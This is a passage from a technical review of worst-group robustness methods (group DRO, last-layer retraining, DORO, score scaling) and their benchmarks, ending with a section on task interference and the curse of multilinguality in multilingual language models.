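ERM's 79.7% on CelebA may be the most striking number in the table. With the same type of network, Sagawa and colleagues had reported 41.1% after long training and 47.8% after tuning. Idrissi and colleagues' best setting combined a penalty of 0.1 with a learning rate of 0.0001. Sagawa and colleagues had used the same penalty in their strong-penalty experiment, but with a tenth of that learning rate, and got 37.8%. With both methods tuned, group DRO's advantage shrank from 41 points to 7 on CelebA and from 28 points to less than 2 on Waterbirds, but on MultiNLI tuning barely helped ERM.

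Later papers do not always use the stronger baseline. For example, Kirichenko and colleagues report 46.9% for ERM on CelebA. A method that scores 85% could therefore appear to gain 38 points over that figure, or 5 over the stronger baseline.

The tuned ERM model still relies on group information, because Idrissi and colleagues used group labels to choose its settings. When they chose by average accuracy instead, every method got much worse. ERM fell by 15.6 points to 57.9%, JTT by 19.7 to 54.4%, group DRO by 14.9 to 65.6% and group subsampling by 10.4 to 68.4%. Group DRO with labels for the whole training set but none for validation did worse than ERM with labels for validation only. Anyone who has labelled the training set can set some of it aside for validation, so in practice the problem is most serious for methods like JTT, whose main attraction is that they need few labels.

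When Idrissi and colleagues trained without early stopping or a strong penalty, group reweighting lost 12 points and group DRO lost 10.3, but group subsampling lost only 1.5, which agrees with the theory.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network like ResNet-50 has a body that turns each image into 2,048 features and a last layer that combines them into a prediction. When the network misclassifies waterbirds on land, the body may not have learned what waterbirds look like, or the last layer may give too much weight to the background.

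Kirichenko and colleagues tested their Waterbirds models on images of birds against plain grey. The model trained with the usual 95% correlation between bird type and background scored 93.7% on the worse of the two bird types, compared with 73.8% on its worst group when the backgrounds were present. Even the model trained without any mismatched backgrounds scored 94%, close to the 95.5% of a model trained on grey backgrounds. The networks had learned to recognise the birds, but misleading backgrounds could override what they had learned.

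Pretraining might explain this, as ImageNet has many pictures of birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with small networks that had no pretraining. Each image in their Dominoes datasets has one picture above another. The top picture, a handwritten 0 or 1, is the spurious feature. The bottom picture is the core feature, which is harder to learn: a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. They then fitted a logistic regression to the network's features on balanced data to measure how much information those features contained about the bottom picture.

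When the two halves always matched in training, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. The logistic regression could still identify the core feature with high accuracy when it was a digit or a piece of clothing, but it was less accurate with cars and trucks, where the core feature is much more complex than the spurious one. When 1% or 5% of the training images had mismatched halves, the logistic regression did almost as well on all three datasets as a network trained on the core halves alone.

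Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), turns this test into a way of training:

1. Train the whole network by ERM.
2. Take a separate set of examples with group labels, keep all of the smallest group, and randomly pick the same number from each of the others.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one to these examples by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.

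They repeat the last two steps with ten random selections and average the weights. The examples come from the validation set, so each selection contains 532 images on Waterbirds and 728 on CelebA. Retraining takes minutes and has only one setting to tune.

DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA, 74.7% on MultiNLI and 70.1% on CivilComments. The published figures that Kirichenko and colleagues cite for group DRO are 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9%, respectively. The comparison is somewhat uneven because DFR trains on validation examples that group DRO uses only for tuning. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. However, DFR needs no group labels for the training set.

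Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used DFR to find out where group DRO's gains come from. On Waterbirds, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and group DRO 90.6%. After they retrained the last layer of both models in the same way, ERM had 91.1% and group DRO 90.0%. On up to six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays, neither group DRO nor reweighting beat ERM by more than one or two points after retraining. Retraining also did not improve the best group DRO models. Group DRO's benefit therefore seems to come mostly from better last-layer weights rather than better features.

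The same seems to be true of regularisation. Of the penalty strengths tried with ERM on CelebA, zero gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest after it. Sagawa and colleagues' strong penalties may therefore have worked mainly by constraining the last layer.

The features depend much more on the pretrained network. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 that had never been trained on Waterbirds, fitted only a last layer to the balanced validation images, and got 88.2%, which is higher than Idrissi and colleagues' tuned ERM. ConvNeXt, a newer network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, reached 94.0% without training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. The larger ImageNet's categories include many of the same bird species. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of whether a method learns good features.

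### What the balanced examples contribute

Some researchers had reported that last-layer retraining helps even if the held-out examples are as unbalanced as the training set, which would mean that training in two stages helps in itself. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tried to explain the effect and found that it mostly disappears under controlled conditions.

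They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the training set and the held-out set, and kept the total amount of data constant. For comparison, they trained ERM models on both sets combined. Retraining the last layer improved results significantly only if the held-out set was more balanced than the training set, and it did harm if the held-out set was less balanced. On CivilComments, retraining the last layer on data with a given balance gave almost the same result as training the entire network on data with that balance. Last-layer retraining thus looks like a form of group balancing that takes little compute and is still useful when labels are scarce.

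MultiNLI was again different. Worst-group accuracy there fell as the groups approached equal size, so perfect balance isn't always the best target.

Hill and colleagues also tested an explanation based on the maximum-margin theory. They trained last layers for ten times the usual number of steps, and the weights had still not converged to the maximum-margin classifier. This is direct evidence that models in these experiments stop well short of the limit the theorems describe, even when only a linear layer is trained. A group's smallest margin was also a poor predictor of its test accuracy.

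### When the features are not good enough

Last-layer retraining depends on ERM having learned the core feature well. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, argue that this happens only if the core feature is less noisy than the spurious one. In their model, the label equals a core signal plus noise with variance $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$. During training, the spurious feature equals the label plus noise with variance $\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$, but at test time it is pure noise. The best predictor on the training data gives the core feature a weight of

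$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2 + \eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

and the spurious feature a weight of 1 − α.

In the simplest case, a network compresses its input into one feature that mixes the core and spurious parts in these proportions. Retraining the last layer can then only rescale the mixture. If the core noise has a quarter of the variance of the spurious noise, the core weight α is 0.8. Restoring the core signal to full strength means multiplying by 1.25, which gives the spurious part a weight of 0.25. If the core noise has four times the variance, α is 0.2, the multiplier is 5, and the spurious part has a weight of 4. Retraining then either leaves the core signal weak or lets in a lot of noise.

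Ye and colleagues prove that, for a two-layer linear network with unlimited data, the error after retraining approaches a value at most $1 + \eta_{\text{core}}^2/\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$ times the lowest possible error if the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise. If the core noise is much larger, the error can be many times the minimum.

They tested this by flipping labels in the training and retraining data while keeping the test labels clean. On Waterbirds, they compared features from the original pretrained network with features from the same network after ERM training on Waterbirds. ERM training raised worst-group accuracy after retraining by 1.8 points when no labels were flipped, but lowered it by 5.5 points when 10% were flipped. It became harmful at 6%, which is just above the share of training images with a misleading background (5%) and close to the threshold predicted by the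 theory. The theory was less accurate on CelebA, where the spurious feature was wrong for 6% of the images but ERM training still helped slightly with 10% of the labels flipped.

Ye and colleagues' remedy is to freeze some features found without the labels, then train the rest by ERM. With 10% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.4% after retraining, against 87.6% for ERM features. With clean labels it was half a point worse than ERM. Methods that focus on misclassified examples suffered most from the noise, with 77.8% for CVaR DRO and 78.6% for JTT. These figures are not comparable with the others in this section because Ye and colleagues defined groups by background alone.

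Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to classifying photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. In the training set, 46% of the benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant ones do, so Le et al. pasted patches onto some of the malignant images to get balanced data for retraining and testing.

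| Group | ERM | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but they define the worst group as the one on which ERM did worst. By the usual definition it rose to 77.7%, because benign lesions without a patch became the new worst group. Out of 1,000 such lesions, the number wrongly flagged as malignant would rise from 57 to 223. Whether catching more cancers justifies these extra false positives is a clinical question that can't be settled using worst-group accuracy.

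Le and colleagues also mapped which parts of the image activate individual features. Some features retained by DFR responded to the lesion when it appeared alone, but to the patch when there was one. Reweighting cannot separate the two signals in such a feature. They caution that such maps may be inaccurate and that one skin dataset is not enough to generalise from.

### Scarce validation data

Most of these experiments use more minority examples for tuning than a real project would have. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set, so 11% of its 1,199 images are waterbirds on land. There would be 14 such images at the training set's proportions, and each mistake would change the group's accuracy by seven percentage points. They warned that tuning would be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set.

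*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared correction methods when data was scarce and both the training and validation sets contained a strong spurious correlation. The shortage of minority examples made tuning and model selection unreliable. Methods that use explanations of a model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and DFR. The most consistent of them generates altered images and has a person or a second model label them, which adds examples to the minority groups. However, the study applied group DRO to a model that was already biased, rather than from the start of training, which may have put group DRO at a disadvantage.

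Group DRO can't raise the weight of a group that has no training examples. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 82.2% with minority examples in the training set and 27.6% without them. A second spurious correlation makes empty or tiny groups more likely, since each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) adds that a few examples may not represent the variety within a group, however much weight they get.

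### Newer pretrained models

Researchers still test new methods with ResNet-50 and BERT, which date from the 2010s, as in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025). Results with newer networks suggest that the choice of network can matter more than the choice between group DRO and last-layer retraining.

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) compares group DRO and DFR on CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with captions. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy with the smaller CLIP model was 75.1% for group DRO and 73.2% for DFR. With the larger model, it was 90.8% and 89.7%. On CelebA, the figures were 84.1% and 80.0% with the smaller model, and 88.3% and 85.6% with the larger one. Group DRO was ahead in every comparison, including on a third dataset, by at most about four points.

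*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) covers four networks, including CLIP and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. It trains only the last layer of each network on Waterbirds and CelebA. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% for ERM, while the averages for the robust methods ranged from 63% to 95%. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the main analysis excludes 33 of the 200 runs for low worst-group accuracy, with a different cut-off for each training method. Excluding the worst runs makes the results look better and more consistent than they were, and the unequal cut-offs can distort the comparison between methods.

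## Benchmark comparisons across many datasets and methods

Most of the experiments above use the same four datasets, and each team tuned its methods differently. In a broad benchmark, one team runs every method on many datasets with the same tuning budget. The team can include kinds of shift that the standard four datasets lack, and can withhold group labels, which real projects seldom have.

### Early results from DomainBed and WILDS

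*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, which tests models on a domain that is missing from the training data. For example, a model might train on photographs and sketches, then classify cartoons. The study compared ERM with eight other methods on seven image datasets. It tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test domain, and trained 45,900 networks in total. ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy, and no method beat it by more than one percentage point. Group DRO, with the training domains as its groups, averaged 65.5%.

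The DomainBed results are weak evidence about worst-group performance. The scores are averages over test domains. Group DRO guards against new mixtures of the training domains, so there was little reason to expect it to help with an entirely new domain. About three-quarters of its deficit relative to ERM also came from a single dataset, DomainNet, where group DRO scored 33.7% and ERM scored 41.2%.

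How settings were chosen mattered more than which method was used. ERM averaged 63.8% accuracy when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings by holding out one training domain at a time, and 68.9% when they used validation data from the test domain. They argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. *ERM++* (2023) showed that tuning ERM more carefully was enough to beat all the recent methods on DomainBed.

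*WILDS* reported similar results on shifts that arise in practice. Group DRO and two methods designed to find features shared across domains generally did no better than ERM, and sometimes did much worse. The exception was CivilComments, where the groups in the test set also appear in training.

### Twelve datasets and four types of shift

Yang and colleagues tested 20 methods on 12 datasets, training more than 10,000 models. They tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method, then repeated the best one with three random seeds. Besides the four standard datasets, they used three sets of chest X-rays, a set of clinical notes for predicting deaths in hospital, and four more image datasets.

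Of their four types of shift, spurious correlation, attribute imbalance (an attribute is scarce) and class imbalance (a label is scarce) correspond to the factors in their version of Bayes' theorem. The fourth is attribute generalisation, where an attribute appears when the model is used but never in training. A dataset can have several types at once.

Their main results are for the hardest setting, in which neither the training set nor the validation set has group labels. Methods that need groups use the classes instead, so "Group DRO" in the table below minimises the loss of the worst class, and last-layer retraining balances only the classes. The figures are worst-group test accuracies, in per cent.

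| Dataset | Types of shift | ERM | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining | CVaR DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious, attribute, class | 69.1 | 73.1 | 89.0 | 75.5 |
| CelebA | Spurious, class | 57.6 | 68.3 | 73.7 | 60.2 |
| MetaShift | Spurious | 82.1 | 83.1 | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| CXRMultisite | Spurious, attribute, class | 50.1 | 59.2 | 60.8 | 50.2 |
| CheXpert | Attribute, class | 41.7 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 50.2 |
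| CivilComments | Attribute, class | 63.2 | 61.5 | 64.4 | 62.9 |
| MIMICNotes | Class | 80.4 | 83.7 | 80.2 | 65.6 |
| MultiNLI | Attribute | 66.4 | 64.1 | 63.8 | 48.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute | 68.6 | 67.4 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| NICO++ | Attribute, class, unseen | 35.0 | 31.1 | 38.0 | 27.8 |
| ImageNetBG | Unseen | 76.8 | 76.4 | 74.4 | 74.8 |
| Living17 | Unseen | 27.7 | 31.1 | 26.3 | 27.3 |
| Mean | | 59.9 | 64.5 | 66.2 | 57.8 |

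The gains occur mainly on datasets with a spurious correlation or a scarce class. On MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR, where attribute imbalance is the only shift, both group DRO and last-layer retraining did slightly worse than ERM. On the three datasets with unseen attributes, each method averaged 46.2%, compared with 46.5% for ERM. The result for attribute imbalance is partly due to the setting, because a method given only class labels cannot identify which attributes are scarce.

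Even these gains come mostly from a few datasets. CheXpert alone accounts for 60% of group DRO's average improvement, and on the other 11 datasets the improvement averages 2.0 points. Last-layer retraining gained between 10 and 35 points on Waterbirds, CelebA, CXRMultisite and CheXpert, but on the other eight datasets it scored 0.6 points lower than ERM on average.

The 89.0% on Waterbirds also needs some caution. Last-layer retraining normally uses validation images, and Sagawa and colleagues had balanced the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set, so a sample with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds is also nearly balanced by group. If Yang and colleagues followed the usual procedure, the method benefited from group information without using group labels.

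A further experiment balanced the training of the network's body and last layer separately. The table shows the percentage-point change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM.

| Main type of shift | Balancing the body | Balancing the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Unseen attributes | −0.4 | −0.4 |

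The first two rows agree with the experiments in which ERM's features were good enough and only the last layer needed correcting. Yang and colleagues conclude from the third row that ERM's features are not sufficient for every kind of shift. A gain of 1.1 points is weak evidence for that, but nothing they tried with the last layer helped in that case. Neither kind of balancing helped with unseen attributes, but in their tests on image datasets, pretraining on larger and more varied collections of images did.

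### Choosing a model without group labels

Idrissi and colleagues had found that worst-group accuracy drops sharply if one chooses settings by average validation accuracy. Yang and colleagues found a simple substitute, worst-class accuracy, which requires only class labels. On six datasets, they compared different criteria for when to stop training with the best possible stopping point. Stopping at the highest average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 15.0 points, and by as much as 30.9 on CheXpert. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy lowered it by only 1.8 points.

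This criterion works when errors on the worst group noticeably lower accuracy on a whole class, which is likely if the class is rare. But errors on a small group may barely affect class accuracy. Only about 6% of the blond people in CelebA's training data are men, so a model could misclassify every blond man and still be right on about 94% of the blond class. The largest drop from using the criterion, 5.0 points, was on CelebA. The criterion should be least reliable when the classes are equal in size and the errors are concentrated in a small part of each.

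Papers that propose new methods still tend to use group labels to choose settings. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* does this for every method it compares, including those that don't use groups in training. This makes the comparison fair but gives little evidence of how the methods would perform without labels. *ProME* (2026) instead sorts its competitors by how much group information each one uses.

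### Worst-group accuracy and precision

Worst-group accuracy measures the share of examples a model gets right in the group where it does worst, but not how reliable its predictions are. Yang and colleagues therefore also measured precision, the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. In their tests, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on the class where precision was worst.

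A made-up screening test shows how this happens. Of 1,000 X-rays, 100 show a disease. One model finds 60 of the 100 and wrongly flags 20 healthy patients, so its accuracy is 60% on the diseased and 98% on the healthy, and 75% of its alarms are correct. A second model finds 90 and wrongly flags 90 healthy patients. Its accuracy is 90% on both groups, so its worst-group accuracy is far better than the first model's 60%, but only half its alarms are correct.

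### Why DRO without groups pursues outliers

CVaR DRO scored two points lower than ERM on average and 18 points lower on MultiNLI, although it should suit this benchmark because it needs no group labels for training. Outliers probably explain part of the gap, because mislabelled examples tend to have high losses. If 1% of the labels are wrong and α is 1.2%, mislabelled examples can take up more than 80% of the total weight.

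*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tested this explanation on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. On the original 5,049 training examples, CVaR DRO and DRO with a χ² ball were both less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. Their training and test losses still fell smoothly, so the optimisation itself was working. The researchers then trained a model by ERM, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining data, both DRO methods became accurate and stable. When the researchers then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ERM got slightly worse and the DRO methods got much worse.

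The removal step alone would be ambiguous evidence, because the examples with the highest losses may include valid data from atypical people as well as errors. The flipped labels are better evidence because the researchers knew which examples were wrong.

Their repair, also called DORO, ignores the worst examples and applies DRO to the rest. For the CVaR version, each training step goes as follows:

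1. Compute the losses in a batch and sort them.
2. Discard the fraction ε with the highest losses.
3. Take a gradient step on the average loss of the worst fraction α of what remains.

With a batch of 200, ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the method drops two examples and trains on about 20 of the other 198. The test accuracies (%) below are for models that Zhai and colleagues chose using validation data with group labels.

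| Method | COMPAS, worst group | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 | 53.9 | 95.0 | 64.6 |
| CVaR DRO | 68.2 | 66.4 | 82.8 | 63.9 |
| CVaR DORO | 69.1 | 72.2 | 92.9 | 68.0 |
| χ² DRO | 67.3 | 67.8 | 83.9 | 65.6 |
| χ² DORO | 69.2 | 68.3 | 82.2 | 67.2 |

DORO raised worst-group accuracy in every case, though on COMPAS it beat ERM by less than half a point. The χ² version lowered average accuracy on CelebA, although Zhai and colleagues write that DORO consistently improves it. The CVaR version did better there, gaining ten points in average accuracy and six in worst-group accuracy. Training became steadier but remained erratic. On CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy from one pass to the next was 8.6 points for ERM, 21.5 for CVaR DRO and 16.8 for CVaR DORO.

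DORO may discard the examples that most need attention. The smallest of the study's 16 CelebA groups has about 0.8% of the data. If its members had the highest losses, setting ε to 0.01 would discard the whole group. DORO relies on outliers having higher losses than valid rare examples, but it does not check that they do.

The theory gives little reassurance for small groups. Zhai and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss on clean data is at most

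$$3\,\max\left\{ \text{DORO objective},\; \frac{\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}} \right\},$$

where α is the smallest group's share of the data and σ² is an upper limit on the average squared loss. With α = 0.008, ε = 0.005 and σ = 1, the second term alone makes the bound 26.6, while guessing between two classes gives a log loss of only 0.69. In practice, the best α on CelebA was about 0.25, some 30 times the smallest group's share.

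*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) also found that DRO without groups could do worse than ERM, with worst-group accuracy close to zero in some cases. Zhai and colleagues tried several criteria for choosing a model without group labels, including the lowest CVaR on validation data, but found none satisfactory and left the question open.

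### Adjusting the scores after training

If the last layer causes most of the problem, even retraining it may be unnecessary. Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, leave the trained model unchanged and multiply its score for each class by a constant. Suppose a model gives a photograph a probability of 0.3 for blond hair and 0.7 for other hair. Multiplying the blond score by 3 raises it to 0.9, which changes the prediction to blond. Multiplying a probability by s is the same as adding log s to the output it comes from, so this method is a version of adding constants after training, as the theory recommends.

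They choose the factors that give the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. In a second version, they sort images into 20 clusters by their features and choose separate factors for each cluster. The table gives worst-group test accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | ERM | ERM, scaled | ERM, scaled by cluster | Group DRO | Group DRO, scaled by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
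| CelebA | 34.5 | 82.8 | 87.2 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| Waterbirds | 76.3 | 81.6 | 89.3 | 88.0 | 90.8 |
| CivilComments | 54.5 | 65.5 | 67.0 | 67.7 | 69.6 |
| FMoW | 34.5 | 35.7 | 36.2 | 33.7 | 36.4 |

On CelebA, scaling the ERM model's scores by one factor per class closed about nine-tenths of the gap between ERM and group DRO. The ERM model evidently predicted blond hair too rarely, and lowering the threshold mostly corrected this. Simple scaling helped less on Waterbirds, probably because the two minority groups there need opposite adjustments. Raising the waterbird score reduces errors on waterbirds on land but increases errors on landbirds on water. Clusters can separate land backgrounds from water backgrounds, so each background can have its own scaling factors.

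Seo and Han report an average accuracy of 95.8% for the scaled ERM model on CelebA, but they chose the factors separately for each measure, so the 82.8% and the 95.8% come from different settings. The method needs some group labels. With 1% of CelebA's validation set, or about 200 images, simple scaling still reached 79.2%, although results varied widely between runs. Scaling by cluster fell to 60.4%.

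Since any model can trade average accuracy for worst-group accuracy in this way, Seo and Han propose comparing the whole range of trade-offs. Their measure, robust coverage, is the area under the curve of the best worst-group accuracy available at each level of average accuracy. On CelebA, JTT's worst-group accuracy before scaling is 75.1%, far above ERM's 34.5%. With simple scaling, the two are almost equal, at 82.9% and 82.8%, and JTT's coverage is lower than ERM's, at 77.3 against 83.0, so JTT had moved along the trade-off without improving it. Group DRO's coverage was 87.3, which suggests that training with group labels gave a real but much smaller advantage.

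### When almost no minority examples exist

Scaling, tuning and retraining all require enough minority examples to measure accuracy. In their 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender tested five correction methods on networks trained by ERM without pretraining, using datasets with very few minority examples. Apart from one small medical dataset, each dataset had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with only eight training images and two validation images in each minority group.

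Over their nine test cases, worst-group accuracy averaged 22% before correction, 36% after last-layer retraining, 48% after group DRO and 63% after counterfactual knowledge distillation, which generates altered images and has someone label them. Distillation had more help than the other methods, because a model trained on balanced data labelled the new images in place of a human expert. Last-layer retraining, by contrast, had to reuse training images, most of which the network already classified perfectly, so there was almost no loss left to reduce.

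The pattern in the averages also reversed in one version of a task to detect cancer in tissue from two hospitals. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 75.6%, the best result of any method, while counterfactual distillation lowered it to 36.2%.

When a group has two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so many settings tie or score highest by luck. On the medical dataset, which had more minority images than the others, one method's average accuracy over the groups was 76.6% with the chosen settings, but slightly different settings would have given 81.1%. Delzer and Bender also tried to find the groups automatically by clustering maps of which pixels influenced each prediction. This produced usable labels in five of the nine cases. In one of those five, only 20% of the images that the clustering put in a minority group belonged there.

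### What averages over benchmarks hide

Averaging scores across datasets assumes that the datasets all measure the same ability. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) tested this assumption using published results from the benchmark of Yang and colleagues. Across methods, scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA and were negatively correlated with those on NICO++. Last-layer retraining ranked first on Waterbirds and second to last on NICO++.

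That example is weaker than it looks, because the same method came first on both datasets in the results without group labels. NICO++ also has only 17,483 test images for 360 combinations of class and attribute, or about 49 per combination, so its worst-group accuracy can depend on a few images.

The more useful contribution is a measure of how much a spurious correlation contributes to a dataset's difficulty. Bell and colleagues train one model by ERM and another with group reweighting, then compare how probable each finds the correct labels in the worst test group:

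$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{ERM model})}$$

A high K means that discouraging the model from using the correlation helps a lot. K is 2.39 on CelebA, 1.32 on Waterbirds, −0.15 on MultiNLI and −0.47 on NICO++. Yang and colleagues use a simpler measure, the mutual information between attribute and label, scaled from 0 to 1. Calculated from the group sizes, it is about 0.67 on Waterbirds and 0.11 on CelebA, although ERM usually does worse on CelebA. Mutual information does not account for how easily a model can learn the attribute or how hard the real task is, both of which affect K.

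Bell and colleagues argue that a valid benchmark should make ERM fail on some groups, separate good methods from bad ones, and rank methods much as other benchmarks with a similar K do. ImageNetBG did not meet any of these criteria, and MultiNLI did not meet the last. Group DRO was the best method on average across all the benchmarks, but resampling, which draws every group equally often, was best when they left out the invalid ones. Similarly, group DRO's lead over subsampling in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments came entirely from MultiNLI.

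Resampling then beat group DRO on six of nine datasets, but by less than a point on average, so the choice between them hardly matters. Choosing the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K gave the best result on only five of eight datasets, and calculating K requires group labels.

Small differences between averages remain common in newer work. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports a mean worst-group accuracy of 71.8% on five tabular benchmarks for group DRO with true group labels. The paper's own method reached 72.6% with estimated groups and 73.7% with true ones. The 0.8-point lead with estimated groups is an average over five datasets, so either method could be clearly better on some of them.

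Like group DRO, benchmarks also usually assume that a minority group will contain the same kinds of examples in use as in training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) drops this assumption. It changed the mix of species within the minority group in Waterbirds, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods fell noticeably. On CelebA, a method that had slightly outperformed the paper's own method on the original data lost about 34.7% after a similar change.

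## Multi-task experiments in which rare tasks lose

The models in the benchmarks above are each trained on a single task. When a model shares parameters across tasks, the tasks can also interfere with each other. A task with little data is especially vulnerable because it has little influence on each update.

### How training on one task raises another's loss

Suppose each training step follows the gradient of a weighted sum of task losses, where task j has weight w_j and the step size is λ. For a small step, a first-order expansion gives the new loss on task i:

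$$\ell_i\Big(\theta - \lambda \sum_j w_j \nabla \ell_j\Big) \;\approx\; \ell_i(\theta) - \lambda \sum_j w_j \, \nabla \ell_i \cdot \nabla \ell_j$$

Training on a task's own examples lowers its loss because the dot product of the task's gradient with itself is never negative. Training on another task raises the first task's loss when the dot product of their gradients is negative, which happens when reducing the two losses requires opposing changes to the parameters.

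Take a common task with weight 0.98 and a rare one with weight 0.02. Both gradients have length 1 and their dot product is −0.1, which is only a mild conflict. The loss on the rare task changes by

$$-\lambda\,\big(0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times (-0.1)\big) = +0.078\,\lambda.$$

The loss on the common task falls by 0.978λ, so the weighted average improves while the rare task gets worse. The rare task would need a weight above 1/11, or about 9%, for its loss to fall. If the dot product were +0.1 instead, the rare task's loss would fall by 0.118λ, almost six times as much as from its own examples alone. Whether sharing helps or harms a rare task therefore depends on the sign of the dot product, which may be close to zero. Positive dot products are also why adding an auxiliary task can help.

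A single step doesn't determine the final model. If the model has enough capacity, it can fit the common task, and that task's gradient then shrinks. In the example, if the angle between the gradients stays the same, the loss on the rare task starts to fall once the common task's gradient is about a fifth of its original length.

If capacity is limited, training may end at a point where neither task's gradient is zero. The weighted sum of the two gradients is zero there, so they point in opposite directions, and the rare task's gradient is 49 times as long as the common task's. A small change in the parameters could still lower the rare task's loss quickly, but only by raising the common task's loss.

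Sampling sets the weight of each task. If training draws examples in proportion to the amount of data each task has, a task with 2% of the data gets a weight of 0.02.

### The curse of multilinguality

Much of the evidence on these effects comes from multilingual language models, where each language is a task. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) introduced XLM-R, a 100-language model, and coined the term "curse of multilinguality". They trained models of a fixed size on different numbers of languages, then tested whether the models could judge if one sentence follows from another.

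In experiments by Conneau and colleagues, training a model on 15 languages instead of 7 improved accuracy, especially in low-resource languages, which have little text to train on. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in every language. Overall accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100. A wider network trained on 30 languages matched the 7-language model, but an even wider one trained on 100 did not. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to the vocabulary, which stayed at 150,000 word pieces as more languages shared it.

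They also varied the sampling exponent, the power to which they raised each language's share of the data. Higher exponents helped English and French and hurt Swahili and Urdu. An exponent of 0.3 gave the best overall accuracy.

Adding text from other languages can help a rare language and hurt a common one. In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), Chang, Arnett and colleagues trained over 10,000 small models on 252 languages. Each model had one target language, to which they added text from ten others. When they added a billion tokens (word pieces) from similar languages, a model with 1 million tokens of its target language did as well as a model trained on 1.22 million tokens of that language alone would. A model with a billion tokens of its target language did only as well as one trained on 370 million alone would.

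A plausible explanation is that a model trained on a million tokens of a language can still learn a lot from related languages, while one trained on a billion has little to gain and mainly loses capacity to them. The largest of these models had only 45 million parameters. Low-resource languages also began to lose when the added text grew relative to the model's capacity. The design also favours the target language, because the model always trains on all of that language's text and uses a vocabulary made for it.

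*Interference Matrix* (2025) found that, across 83 languages, low-resource languages were more vulnerable to interference and more likely to harm performance in other languages. Interference was asymmetric, so one language could harm another without being harmed in return. It was more closely related to writing system than to language family.

### Whether larger models escape the curse

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, fitted a formula for the curse as part of a study of 774 training runs, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. For K languages, N parameters and D_t training tokens in the target language, the loss is

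$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{0.11}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{-0.04}}{D_t^{\,\beta}}.$$

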